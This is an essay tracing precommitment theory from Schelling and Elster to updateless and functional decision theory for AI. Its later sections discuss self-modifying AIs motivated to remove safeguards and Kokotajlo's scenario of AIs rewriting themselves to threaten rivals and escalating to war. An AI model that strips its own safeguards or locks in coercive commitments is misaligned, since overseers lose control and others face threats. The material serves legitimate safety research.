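# Precommitment and self-binding: from Schelling and Elster to decision theory for AI

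## What did Schelling and Elster mean by binding oneself, and when is it rational?

Precommitment, or self-binding, means acting now to make one's later self more likely to do what one now prefers. People usually do this by removing options or making them less attractive. For example, a smoker throws out the cigarettes, or a saver puts money in an account that stays locked until December. An outside arrangement that binds someone, such as a rope, a contract or that locked account, is called a commitment device. The American economist Thomas Schelling studied precommitment from the 1950s onwards, first as a way to win bargains and later as a way to govern oneself. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster brought it into the theory of rationality with *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). The title refers to the hero of Homer's *Odyssey*, who wanted to hear the Sirens' deadly song and survive, so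 he had his crew plug their own ears and tie him to the mast.

Self-binding benefits someone only if other people may treat her differently when they see she has fewer options, or if she expects to make a later choice that she now considers bad. If she chooses alone and will want tomorrow what she wants today, an extra option does her no harm, because she can ignore it.

### Binding oneself to move other people

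Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines the buyer and seller of a house who know everything about each other. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller would accept much less. Any price in between is better for both than no sale. The buyer announces that he will not pay more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him, because he would pay $19,000 rather than lose the house.

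So the buyer first makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. At $16,000 he still comes out $4,000 ahead. At $16,001 the house would cost him $21,001, more than it is worth to him, so he would walk away. His announcement is now true, and he only has to show the seller the contract. He never pays the forfeit, and he gains because he made every price above $16,000 worse for himself.

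The trick works only if the seller knows about the bet and the buyer cannot get out of it. Schelling points out that the seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, and threaten otherwise to sell at $16,000, in which case the third party collects nothing. The buyer therefore does better to bet with a third party who is hard to reach, or with many of them. The trick can also fail if the seller has already committed himself to $19,000. Both are then stuck, like the drivers in the game of Chicken, who race at each other to see who swerves.

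Threats, too, need a commitment to be credible. Suppose a union threatens a costly strike over a few cents an hour. If the employer refuses, striking would cost the union more than the raise is worth, so an employer who realizes this will ignore a threat backed only by words. Union leaders can make the threat credible by persuading their members that management could easily pay $2 and that any negotiator who settles for less is incompetent. The leaders can then no longer call off the strike, and the employer can see that they can't.

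Promises are hard to make credible for the same reason. In Schelling's example, a kidnapper would like to let his prisoner go, and the prisoner would gladly swear not to inform on him. Once free, though, the prisoner has every reason to talk. The kidnapper foresees this, and both lose because the prisoner cannot bind himself to stay silent. One way out is for the prisoner to commit, in front of the kidnapper, an act that would expose him to blackmail. Similarly, a company that others can sue can borrow money because lenders know it will have to repay them.

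The game theorist Myerson (2009) points out in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that a threat or promise is useful for its effect on what the other person does, but once that person has acted, the speaker may have no reason left to carry it out. He also shows how a relationship can take the place of a contract. Two players each choose to be friendly or aggressive. Mutual friendliness gives them 30 each, mutual aggression gives them 20 each, and an aggressor who meets a friendly player gets 50 and leaves the other with nothing. If they play this game twice, the promise "be friendly now and I will be friendly next time" is worthless, since each player does better by being aggressive in the last round whatever happened before. Suppose instead that the second round is a different game, in which mutual friendliness gives 50 each, mutual aggression gives 20 each, and an aggressor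 facing a friendly player gets only 40. Each player now does best to match the other, so either friendliness or hostility can last. The players can therefore follow a friendly first round with mutual friendliness and an aggressive one with mutual aggression. A player who cheats in the first round then gains 20 but loses 30 in the second, which makes the promise believable.

In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short 1993 memoir of how *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) came about, Schelling describes his later work as applying "the strategy of self-commitment to problems of self-management". Self-management does resemble bargaining, but it differs in two ways. A house buyer's bet that he won't pay above a certain price is useless if the seller hasn't heard of it, whereas a dieter can lock the larder in secret. The dieter also hopes to do what he has bound himself to do every day, while someone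 who makes a threat hopes never to carry it out. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) separates strategic from nonstrategic precommitment, a distinction that matters for when binding is rational.

### Binding a later self

The economic theory of self-binding begins with Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), which has the mast scene from the *Odyssey* as its epigraph. Strotz argues that a person who makes the best possible plan for spending her money will generally not stick to it, even if everything turns out as she expected. This is time inconsistency, which means preferring one action in advance and a different one when the time comes, despite having learned nothing unexpected.

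The cause is how people discount delayed rewards. Suppose an agent divides the value of a reward by 1 + t, where t is the number of days she must wait. On Monday she considers a choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. The 16 is a day away and worth 16/2 = 8 to her, while the 30 is two days away and worth 30/3 = 10, so she prefers to wait for the 30. On Tuesday the 16 is available immediately and worth the full 16, while the 30 is a day away and worth 30/2 = 15, so she takes the 16.

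Her curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, a pattern economists call hyperbolic discounting. On Monday, she values a reward a third less if it comes on Wednesday rather than Tuesday, but by Tuesday the same one-day delay cuts its value by half. Her preference flips about three and a half hours before the 16 is due.

Exponential discounting never produces such a flip. An exponential discounter multiplies a reward by a fixed fraction k for each day of waiting. On Monday she compares 16k with 30k², and on Tuesday 16 with 30k. Tuesday's comparison is Monday's with both sides divided by k, so she prefers the same option on both days. She waits for the 30 if k is above 16/30, or about 0.53.

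| How the agent discounts | Monday: 16 on Tuesday | Monday: 30 on Wednesday | Tuesday: 16 now | Tuesday: 30 tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic, dividing by 1 + t | 8 | **10** | **16** | 15 |
| Exponential, k = 0.6 | 9.6 | **10.8** | 16 | **18** |
| Exponential, k = 0.5 | **8** | 7.5 | **16** | 15 |

The agent in the last row is just as impatient on Tuesday as the hyperbolic one, but she was equally impatient on Monday, so her preferences on the two days agree and she has no reason to bind herself.

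Strotz proves the general result. In his model, a person at date τ gives consumption at date t a weight λ(t − τ), which depends only on how far off it is. She plans her spending so that the weight times the satisfaction from spending a little more is the same at every date. As τ moves forward, the weights change, and her old plan remains the best one only if every remaining weight is multiplied by the same number. Only weights of the form kᵗ meet this condition. The result restricts how she weighs distance in time, but she can still treat particular calendar dates differently. She may value champagne more on her birthday than on other days and still be consistent, provided that she gives the birthday the same extra value in January as in September.

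Economists call the agent sophisticated if she foresees the flip and naive if she doesn't. (Strotz called the naive agent a "spendthrift".) On Monday the naive agent expects to wait for the 30, so she sees no point in a commitment device, and on Tuesday she takes the 16. The sophisticated agent knows on Monday that she will take the 16, which she values at 8 that day. A device that forces her to wait would get her the 30 on Wednesday, which she values at 10 on Monday. She would give up as much as 6 of the 30 for the device, because 24 on Wednesday is also worth 8 to her on Monday.

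If no commitment device is available, she can still do what Strotz calls consistent planning and choose the best plan among those she will actually carry out. This can leave her with less than a naive agent gets. Suppose someone offers each of them 9 on Monday. The naive agent refuses because she expects a later reward that is worth 10 to her on Monday. The sophisticated agent accepts because she knows she would actually end up with a reward worth only 8 to her on Monday. She gets 9, while the naive agent later gets 16, the reward that was worth 8 on Monday. Foresight is most useful to people who also have a way to commit themselves.

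Strotz found many examples of self-binding in everyday life, including Christmas savings clubs with poor returns and his own choice to have his salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, even though this meant forgoing interest. He was puzzled that people do not bind themselves more often, and he attributed this to uncertainty. A device that keeps the Tuesday agent from taking the 16 on a whim also keeps her from taking it when she needs it for the doctor, which is why people also value keeping their options open.

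The economists Gul and Pesendorfer cite experiments that found this reversal. Subjects preferred the smaller, earlier reward when it was immediate, but the larger, later one when both were in the future. Gul and Pesendorfer explain these choices with a model of self-control in which preferences stay consistent over time. So the experiments show the reversal, but not whether it comes from two selves with different aims.

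### Changing tastes and rival selves

Most changes of preference do not call for self-binding. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, illustrates the difference with a hotel room. When he knows that he will want to watch a film tonight, he ordinarily makes sure that the room has a television. In other cases, he asks for a room without one precisely because he knows he will want to watch, and would even pay extra to have the set disconnected.

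A person whose wants change with the time of day or the season can weigh them all fairly. In July she books a ski holiday based on what she will want in February. Schelling compares her in this role to a referee standing above the passing selves, but he is interested in the case where there is no referee. A smoker wants a cigarette after dinner, but at noon wants never to smoke again. These two selves take turns in control, and each has strong views about what happens during the other's turn. They cannot easily strike a deal because they are never present at the same time. Schelling says only that people act as if they had two selves.

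Schelling's main example is Captain Ahab in an early film of *Moby Dick*. The whale has taken Ahab's leg, and the ship's blacksmith comes to sear the stump with a red-hot iron while three sailors hold Ahab down. Ahab begs them to stop, though he is lucid and knows what an unseared wound will do to him. They go ahead, and he bears no grudge afterwards. Schelling first thought this was an easy case, in which any friend would side with the Ahab who wants to live.

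Later in the same lectures Schelling is no longer sure. A survivor's thanks prove little, because the self who gives thanks is not the one who feels the iron. Schelling can say bravely that in Ahab's place he would want the burning done, but he is in no danger of being burned, and if he were, he would beg as Ahab does. He decides that asking whether an hour of agony is worth the years that follow is like asking whether one person's pain outweighs another person's life, and he has no way to settle it. He notices that he sides with the self who is not in pain.

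Strotz had met the same problem in 1955, when he wrote that the individual over time is "an infinity of individuals". Elster suggested that one self usually plans ahead and sets traps for the other, which thinks only of the present episode, and that this might mark the planner as the authentic one. Schelling reports the idea without adopting it, and says elsewhere in the lectures that both selves may be authentic. He also worries about which self would bind the other first. If the law enforced promises to oneself, Mr Hyde could bind Dr Jekyll to keep the potion in stock. And a man who has arranged a heavy fine for smoking may learn that he is dying and might as well smoke. For such reasons Schelling does not ask the law to enforce private vows, though he would like to see some cautious experiments.

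### Elster's conditions

Schelling's examples run from alarm clocks across the room to tattoos that warn bartenders. Elster's 1979 book tries to say what they have in common. To bind oneself, on his account, is to carry out one decision at an earlier time in order to make another decision more likely at a later time. The smoker who leaves her cigarettes at home by accident has not bound herself, however well the evening goes. Elster also requires a positive act, as opposed to merely leaving something undone. The conditions that have drawn most discussion are these:

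- The earlier act must set up some causal process in the outside world.
- If it changes the options available later, the new set must not simply contain the old one. Saving money so as to have more choices next year is no case of self-binding.
- The earlier act must meet less inner resistance than the later one would have met without it. A smoker too weak to refuse a cigarette gains nothing from a cure that takes just as much willpower.

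Penalties can satisfy the condition on options. A smoker who tells her friends that she is quitting can still smoke, but she can no longer do so without sarcastic remarks, and Elster counts that as the loss of an option.

In *Rational Self-Commitment*, the philosopher Bruno Verbeek (2007) criticizes Elster's definition, arguing that whether an act binds doesn't depend on how easy it was. This seems right about what binding means, though Elster's condition does help explain when binding is useful. Verbeek also reads Elster as requiring the later options to be a strict subset of what they would have been. That would exclude a man who avoids the pub by going to an evening lecture, since the lecture gives him new options. This objection depends on the strict reading. Under the looser wording given above, the lecture counts as binding because the new options don't include the pub.

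Elster insists that self-binding work through the outside world because he has little faith in what he calls decisions to decide. Someone who has failed to stop smoking five times has good evidence that a sixth attempt will fail, so relying on her weak will again would be a factual mistake. Verbeek traces a deeper reason to Elster's idea of preference. If preferring x to y just means choosing x when offered both, nobody can choose against her preference at the moment of action. Once her preference has reversed, only a change in her options can alter what she does, even if she remembers having decided otherwise.

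### Can a decision bind by itself?

Verbeek retells the story with Ulysses as an office worker in Troy. He is walking home to Penelope and dinner in the suburb of Ithaca, past a bar called the Sirens. He prefers to go home, but foresees that when his friends call out to him he will prefer to stay and drink. He expects only his preference to change, not to go mad or lose his willpower. Elster would advise him to take another street. Verbeek thinks that Ulysses can simply decide to go home, and that this decision would help make it rational to keep walking.

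He builds on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of what plans are for. People have little time and imperfect information, and they make mistakes when hurried. Settling some questions early lets them think those questions through calmly and leave the details for later. Someone who has decided to attend a conference still has to choose a train, but she no longer considers going to the faculty meeting that day instead. Plans work only if they have some inertia, so that a person does not reopen them unless she learns something new. Ulysses learns nothing new at the door of the bar. He foresaw the friends, the singing and his own change of heart when he decided, so although he can still go in, it would now be a mistake.

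Critics call this bootstrapping, because it seems that a person cannot create a reason to do something just by deciding to do it. Verbeek replies with the example of a mother who has one treat and two equally deserving children. She decides to toss a coin and give the treat to Peter on heads and to Jane on tails. The coin lands tails, and fairness now requires that Jane get the treat. The mother could just as well have assigned tails to Peter, so her decision created the reason to give the treat to Jane.

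The reply shows that decisions can sometimes create reasons, but it does little to show that Ulysses's decision created one. Jane has a claim because a fair procedure picked her, whereas no procedure picked Ithaca. Verbeek is inclined to think that Ulysses's reasons rest only on his being a worse judge outside the bar than he was at the office. His earlier decision would then have the same authority as a doctor's advice, which a patient follows because the doctor was better placed to judge. *Making Up One's Self* (2002), a Harvard dissertation, denies past decisions even that authority. It argues that a commitment neither constrains later conduct nor supplies a reason for it, and guides the agent only if she makes the decision afresh when the time comes.

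Elster and Verbeek are partly answering different questions. Elster asks what will get Ulysses home, while Verbeek asks what would be wrong with his going in. A man who knows he ought to walk on but goes in anyway needs to take the other street, whichever of them is right about the philosophy. Verbeek accepts this and recommends outside measures for anyone who expects not to act on his own best reasons.

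His most useful case is Mark, an eleven-year-old boy who finds girls disgusting. Mark has watched slightly older boys lose their heads over girls and expects the same to happen to him. Like Ulysses, he prefers one thing now and knows that he will prefer the opposite later. Yet a vow of chastity would be silly, because what is good for a boy of eleven is not always good for a boy of sixteen, and Mark has no reason to think he will be a worse judge of it at sixteen. Binding is therefore justified only if the agent has some reason to distrust her later judgement, as well as foreseeing a change of preference.

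Such reasons are easy to name when the trouble is drink, exhaustion or a crowd of friends shouting from a doorway, but harder to pin down in the Monday and Tuesday example, where only the closeness of the 16 changes. Strotz was willing to trust people's choices about their own future as long as none of the dates was near, which implies that nearness distorts judgment. But Schelling's second thoughts about Ahab suggest that distance can distort it too, since a man who is far from the iron may underrate the pain. An agent who binds herself ought to be able to say whether nearness or distance is misleading her.

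The house buyer does not have to meet this test, because there is nothing wrong with his later judgement. If the seller held out for $19,000, a buyer who had made no bet would be right to pay it, and the bet is worth having because the seller knows this.

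## How did precommitment become updateless decision theory?

The house buyer binds himself because the seller will react, and Ulysses binds himself because his wants will change. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) found that the ability to bind oneself can also save a perfectly rational agent from a sure loss when nobody else will react and the agent's wants will stay the same.

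### Satan's Apple

In their main example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, so that the offers end after a finite time. Eve may keep any finite number of pieces, but if she takes infinitely many, she loses her place in the Garden of Eden. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, assigns values to the outcomes. The first piece is half the apple and worth 1/2 to Eve, the next is worth 1/4, and so on, so the whole apple is worth 1. Expulsion lowers her total by 10.

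Taking one more piece never turns a finite number of pieces into an infinite one, so Eve is better off taking each piece, whatever she does about the others. She therefore takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she had refused everything she would have 0, and if she had stopped after ten pieces she would have 1023/1024.

Arntzenius and colleagues argue that Eve makes no mistake, provided that her choice about one piece has no influence on her later choices. They compare her to an endless row of advisors in separate cubicles, each deciding about a single piece. Advisor 37 knows that his answer won't affect anyone else's, so he should tell her to take piece 37. Planning to stop after a million pieces doesn't help, because the next piece is also worth having and Eve can drop the plan when it arrives. She needs to bind herself at the start to some finite number of pieces, and the binding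 has to be perfect. If she had even a one-in-ten-million chance of taking each later piece, independently of the rest, she would be certain to end up with infinitely many.

Nobody faces infinitely many offers, so this example alone might not trouble anyone much. A better-known puzzle gives a similar result with a single choice.

### Newcomb's problem

A player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. Earlier, a predictor who is almost always right put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that the player would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that the player would take both.

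An agent who follows evidential decision theory judges an act by how well things are likely to go given that she performs it. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes one. An agent who follows causal decision theory counts only what her act would cause. The million is already in the box or it isn't, and either way she gets $1,000 more by taking both, so she does.

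If the player learns about the game before the prediction and can commit herself to taking one box, she should. As Schwarz notes in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, nobody disputes this. Her situation then resembles the house buyer's, except that she doesn't need a contract to show, because the predictor can tell what she will do.

The evidential agent also needs to bind herself if both boxes are transparent. She can see what they contain, so she takes both to get the extra $1,000. The predictor foresees this and leaves the large box empty. An agent who would take only the large box, whatever she saw, would usually find $1 million in it.

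### The Binding Principle

Arntzenius and colleagues say that Eve suffers because she cannot bind herself, not because she is irrational. Meacham calls the general idea the Binding Principle: a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves.

Meacham rejects this reply by comparing it with an older one. In the puzzle Death in Damascus, a man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, is waiting in the city where she expects him. An agent who follows causal decision theory can't settle on either city, since any reason to think he will go to Aleppo is a reason to prefer Damascus, and vice versa. Some philosophers point out that the trouble goes away if he can toss a coin whose result Death cannot foresee, which gives him a 50% chance of survival. Meacham answers that this is a different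 problem, and that a man without such a coin still needs advice. In the same way, saying that Eve would be fine if she could bind herself describes a different situation from the one she is in.

He would accept the excuse if every possible rule led unbound agents to disaster. But some rules don't, and he constructs one, which he calls cohesive decision theory. A strategy s assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face. She scores each strategy by

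CoEU(s) = Σ c₀(w : s) · u₀(w),

where the sum runs over all possible worlds w, c₀(w : s) is the probability she initially gave to w on the supposition that she follows s, and u₀(w) is the value she initially gave to w. She then performs whatever act the best strategy assigns to the problem in front of her. In other words, she does what she would have bound herself to do. Eve may now stop at some large finite number, and the player facing glass boxes takes only one.

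The philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen had already proposed rules with similar effects. McClennen's rule, resolute choice, is to carry out an earlier plan because one adopted it, even where a fresh choice would go the other way. Verbeek defends a similar rule against Elster's demand for an outside device. Unlike cohesive decision theory, resolute choice requires the agent to have actually made a plan. If Eve planned to stop at a thousand pieces, a resolute Eve has to stop there. A cohesive Eve works out afresh what it would have been best to bind herself to, whether or not she made a plan.

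Neither rule cures weakness of will. Meacham admits that, under his theory, an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of the local bar should go there even if she expects to start drinking, because the best strategy is to go and not drink. Ulysses, who expected to give in to the Sirens, would do better to have himself tied to the mast than to follow either rule.

### Counterfactual mugging

Resolute choice gives no guidance to someone who never had the chance to make a plan. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) describes such a case. Omega, an imaginary being that predicts people's choices and never lies, tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which came up tails. It asks you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. You will never meet Omega again.

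| What you would do on tails | Result on heads | Result on tails | Average before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | +$10,000 | −$100 | **+$4,950** |
| Refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After the coin lands tails, paying is a sure loss of $100, so both causal and evidential agents refuse. If you had known about the game in advance, you could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if you refused, much as Schelling's buyer did. But you hear about the game only after the coin has landed, when signing a contract can no longer earn you anything.

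### Choosing a policy

Wei Dai (2009) proposed a decision procedure that pays in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, and it soon became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). He asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which receives all the AI's memories and observations as input and returns an output. The world is a program that runs this algorithm at certain points, and the AI may be unsure which of several programs it lives in. To predict the AI, Omega has to work out what the same algorithm would return, so the algorithm's output affects Omega's prediction as well as the AI's behaviour. The AI considers how each possible world would go if the algorithm returned "pay" and if it returned "refuse", and weights the worlds by its prior, the probabilities it had before making any observations.

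In Wei Dai's example, the AI starts with $100. If it pays when asked, it ends with nothing in the branch where it is asked and $10,100 in the other, an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it has $100 in both. So it pays, even though it has seen how the coin fell.

Despite its name, an updateless agent still responds to evidence. It uses its prior to score rules, but a rule can call for different actions after different observations. In another of his examples, the AI watches someone draw balls from an urn that holds five red and five white ones, and must give the probability that each ball will be red. The best rule is to answer with the share of red balls among those left, so the AI's answers change after every draw exactly as an ordinary reasoner's would.

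The 2009 version picked the best output for each input separately, and this could go wrong. Suppose the AI sees a coin and then chooses $10 or $20, but gets nothing unless it would have made the same choice had the coin landed the other way. If it expects that it would have chosen $10 in the other case, it chooses $10 now. In 2010 Wei Dai changed the theory so that the agent chooses a whole policy, a rule that says what it does in each situation it might meet. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the new version as

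EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where f is a policy, the sum runs over the possible histories E of the world, M(f, E) is the probability of history E if the agent follows f, and U(E) is its value. The agent finds the policy f\* with the highest score once, and on receiving input X it returns f\*(X). Apart from the notation, this is close to Meacham's formula.

Such an agent does not need a separate act of binding. It makes the same calculation with the same probabilities before the toss and after tails, so its later self always does what its earlier self wanted. For a similar reason, the exponential discounter in the Monday and Tuesday example does not need a locked account. The agent also does not need advance warning about Omega, because it can work out the best policy after hearing of the game.

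*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents a close relative of UDT. Its agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) explains the idea with a calculator. If you predict that it will show 76 when someone enters 34 + 42, you haven't influenced the calculator, but your prediction and its display both depend on the same function, addition. On this view, the prediction and the player's choice in Newcomb's problem both depend on the player's decision procedure in the same way.

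A learning agent can choose policies in practice, at least in a toy problem. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a test on a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the open box and either $10 or nothing in the closed one. The agent chose how often to take only the closed box, and the predictor read that policy with varying accuracy. With these payoffs, taking only the closed box is better when the predictor is more than 55% accurate. The agent, which knew the payoffs, consistently found the best policy.

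### Agents that can rewrite themselves

AI researchers had a practical reason to care about all this. Soares and Fallenstein argued in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) that aligning smarter-than-human systems with human interests requires a better account of good decisions than the standard theories provide, and they named policy selection as a promising start. An AI that can edit its own code can bind itself far more thoroughly than Ulysses could. If its decision procedure leads to choices it now wants to prevent, it has a motive to replace that procedure. Demski explains in *Understanding Trust* that this matters for safety because designers have to ensure both that a system starts out with the right safeguards and that it will not be motivated to remove them. An agent that already acts as it would have committed to act has one less motive to change itself.

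Designers might start with a causal agent and let it rewrite itself into an updateless one. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023) describes this change as a commitment to act from then on as the agent would have wanted to commit if it had known about each problem when it made the change. The agent's commitments therefore depend on when it makes the change and what it believes at that time.

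Precommitment has a serious limit for a causal agent, which will bind itself only where doing so can still influence the prediction. Suppose the agent rewrites itself at noon and plays Newcomb's problem twice that evening. One predictor studied its code at 11 a.m. and the other at 1 p.m. At noon the agent can still influence the later prediction, so it commits itself to taking one box in that game and wins $1,000,000. It can't influence the earlier prediction, so it still takes both boxes in the other game and gets $1,000. An agent that had been updateless all along would probably have won $1,000,000 in each game. Meacham makes the same point with a predictor who acts before the player is born.

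Schwarz raises a different doubt about committing in advance. In a game he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon fills the closed box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the Revenge game, but those who would one-box in the original get $1,000 and the others get $1,001,000. If the two games are equally likely, people who would two-box in the original get $500 more on average. This is a reason against a blanket vow to take one box. It is a weaker objection to UDT, because an updateless agent weighs both games by its prior and may decide to two-box, though its success depends on whether that prior fits its world. A commenter replied that people often reward those they judge trustworthy, whereas demons who punish the trustworthy are rare.

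### The Bomb case

The strongest challenge to the theory is a thought experiment in MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs you $100. Taking Left is free, but it contains a live bomb that will burn you slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take Right. She would have put no bomb in Left if she had predicted that you would take it. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note explaining all this, and you are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect how anyone treats you later.

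Causal and evidential agents take Right and pay the $100. A functional or updateless agent takes Left and burns to death. Evaluated from the prior, a policy of taking Right costs $100 every time, while a policy of taking Left costs nothing unless the predictor errs, which happens once in a trillion trillion cases. Left is therefore the better policy by this measure unless avoiding the death is worth more than $100 × 10²⁴, or a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

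MacAskill thinks any decision theory must satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires you to choose the best option when you are certain what each one will bring you. Someone who sees the bomb and takes Left violates this principle. So does anyone who pays Omega after tails, since they also give up a sure gain. The same objection therefore already applied to counterfactual mugging, but the stakes are higher in the Bomb case.

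Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, had made the objection a year earlier with a case of blackmail. In his example, you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and nobody will ever blackmail you again. He calls refusing "insane". An agent following functional decision theory refuses because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed, but Schwarz objects that you are already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He grants that an engineer might have reason to build an agent that refuses, but says the engineer could also do this by giving an agent that follows causal decision theory enough pride to prefer ruin to submission. He also admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

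Defenders answer that in the Bomb case we are judging a policy by the one outcome in a trillion trillion where it fails. A gambler who took a bet at those odds and lost would have no reason to call the bet foolish. Some add that your decision to take Left makes it overwhelmingly likely that there is no bomb. The gambler comparison supports the policy, but it doesn't quite fit the person looking at the bomb, who can still take Right, whereas a gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide. DiGiovanni makes a related point about Newcomb's problem in *Against dynamic consistency*, arguing that the earlier self wins by getting the predictor to expect one-boxing, but the later self gains nothing, from its own perspective, by then taking one box.

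### Commitment instead of rational choice

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Elias Schmied suggests that the two sides are answering different questions. (LessWrong is the online forum where Nesov and Wei Dai published their posts.) He proposes that decision theory is about which choices are rational, while UDT and its relatives belong to "commitment theory", which studies how we should force our future selves to be irrational. He asks readers to make one "great commitment" now to always do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to.

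His commitment theorist behaves just like a functional agent. Schmied tests this on his own version of the Bomb case, in which Right holds a glitter bomb that would take hours to clean up, and the prediction is about exactly what you would do on seeing the live bomb in Left. His character reaches for Right but finally takes Left out of loyalty to a past self. This account requires only the commitment to be rational, not the choice it led to. In a comment on the post, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran makes nearly the same distinction, between which act is rational and which decision procedure is rational. He thinks Newcomb problems show that the best procedure need not produce the best act.

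This makes the disagreement easier to understand, but it brings back a limit that UDT was supposed to remove. A commitment made today can influence only later predictions. Schmied thinks this hardly matters for people, since nobody has been predicting them closely enough. It could matter more for a program, because someone may have kept a copy of the old code.

Schmied also calls the great commitment tautologically good. This is hasty, because Newcomb's Revenge shows that a commitment's value depends on what the agent will meet, and an agent that commits in haste may commit to the wrong thing. The proposal also requires a decision made in calm reflection to hold when the agent faces a live bomb. Schmied believes that it can, and compares it to telling yourself at night to get up early and then doing so. Elster had little faith in bare resolutions and would have wanted an external constraint,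 such as a rope.

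## When does committing early do harm?

A hasty commitment is most tempting when other agents are also deciding what to commit to. Game theorists usually illustrate this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each can swerve or drive straight on. Each driver most wants to drive straight on while the other swerves, and a crash is the worst outcome for both. If one driver visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window, the other does best to swerve. Schelling's union leaders gained in the same way by losing the power to back down. But if both drivers throw out their wheels at the same moment, they crash.

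### The race to be first

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) warned that advanced AI systems could get into commitment races, in which each agent gains by committing before the others and so commits before it has thought enough. His argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can largely dictate what the other does.

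An agent commits first, in this sense, if it commits before it learns what the other will do, regardless of which commitment comes earlier in time. If an agent works out on Monday that its rival will make an unbreakable commitment on Tuesday, it is already second, and a coward will start adapting on Monday. Merely thinking about a rival can therefore put an agent at a disadvantage, which gives each agent a reason to commit while it still knows little.

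In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish bullies heavily. One counts as bullying any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution, the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. Years later they meet, each asks for what it considers fair, and their commitments force them into all-out war.

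Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents who foresee this problem can fall into it. They have a reason to think for longer, but the advantage of going first leads them to commit sooner than would be best for them as a group. Humans have some protection because they can't bind themselves at will. A friend of his, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but fortunately she couldn't make the threat credible. A program that can alter its own code may lack this protection. Kokotajlo thinks the stakes justify much more work on preventing disaster, though he doesn't predict one.

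Adopting UDT amounts to making many commitments at once. Agents in a commitment race have a reason to adopt it early, when their priors may still be poor.

### What Alice had not thought of

*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) shows what can go wrong if the prior leaves something out. In its version of Chicken, Alice sees a predictor's move before making her own. An ordinary predictor knows exactly how she will respond, so although he moves first, his move depends on her policy. He dares if she would then swerve, and he swerves if she would dare regardless.

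Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and he dares, and −10 if they crash. The predictor may be "crazy", meaning he dares whatever her policy is. Her prior probability that he is crazy is p.

| Alice's policy | Against an ordinary predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 (he swerves) | −10 (they crash) | −10p |
| Swerve if he dares | −1 (he dares) | −1 (he dares) | −1 |

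Always daring is better while p is below 1/10. Once p exceeds 1/10, she should swerve when he dares.

Now suppose Alice committed to always daring without ever having thought of the crazy type of predictor, who dares no matter what. She expects the predictor to swerve, and she thinks of this type only after he dares. If he is crazy and she keeps to her plan, they crash.

Macé and colleagues call an agent that keeps to its plan here closed-minded. They recommend open-minded updatelessness. When an open-minded agent conceives of something new, it revises its prior to what it now thinks the prior should have been, then follows the policy it should have chosen at the start. If Alice decides that she should have considered the two types equally likely, always daring scores −5 and swerving scores −1, so she swerves. His daring made her aware that he might be crazy, but she remains updateless in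 that she doesn't treat it as evidence that he is.

An ordinary predictor can exploit this openness. He foresees that if he dares, Alice will think of the crazy type, revise her prior and swerve, so he dares and she gets −1. If Alice were closed-minded, he would have swerved and she would have got 0. Alice could refuse to revise her plan whenever revising it would let someone exploit her, but then she would crash into any crazy predictor she met. Macé and colleagues accept the risk of exploitation because always daring is the worse policy under Alice's revised prior. That seems right if the revised prior is sound, but it may not be, because she works it out in the middle of a confrontation, prompted by her opponent's move.

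### Learning which prior to use

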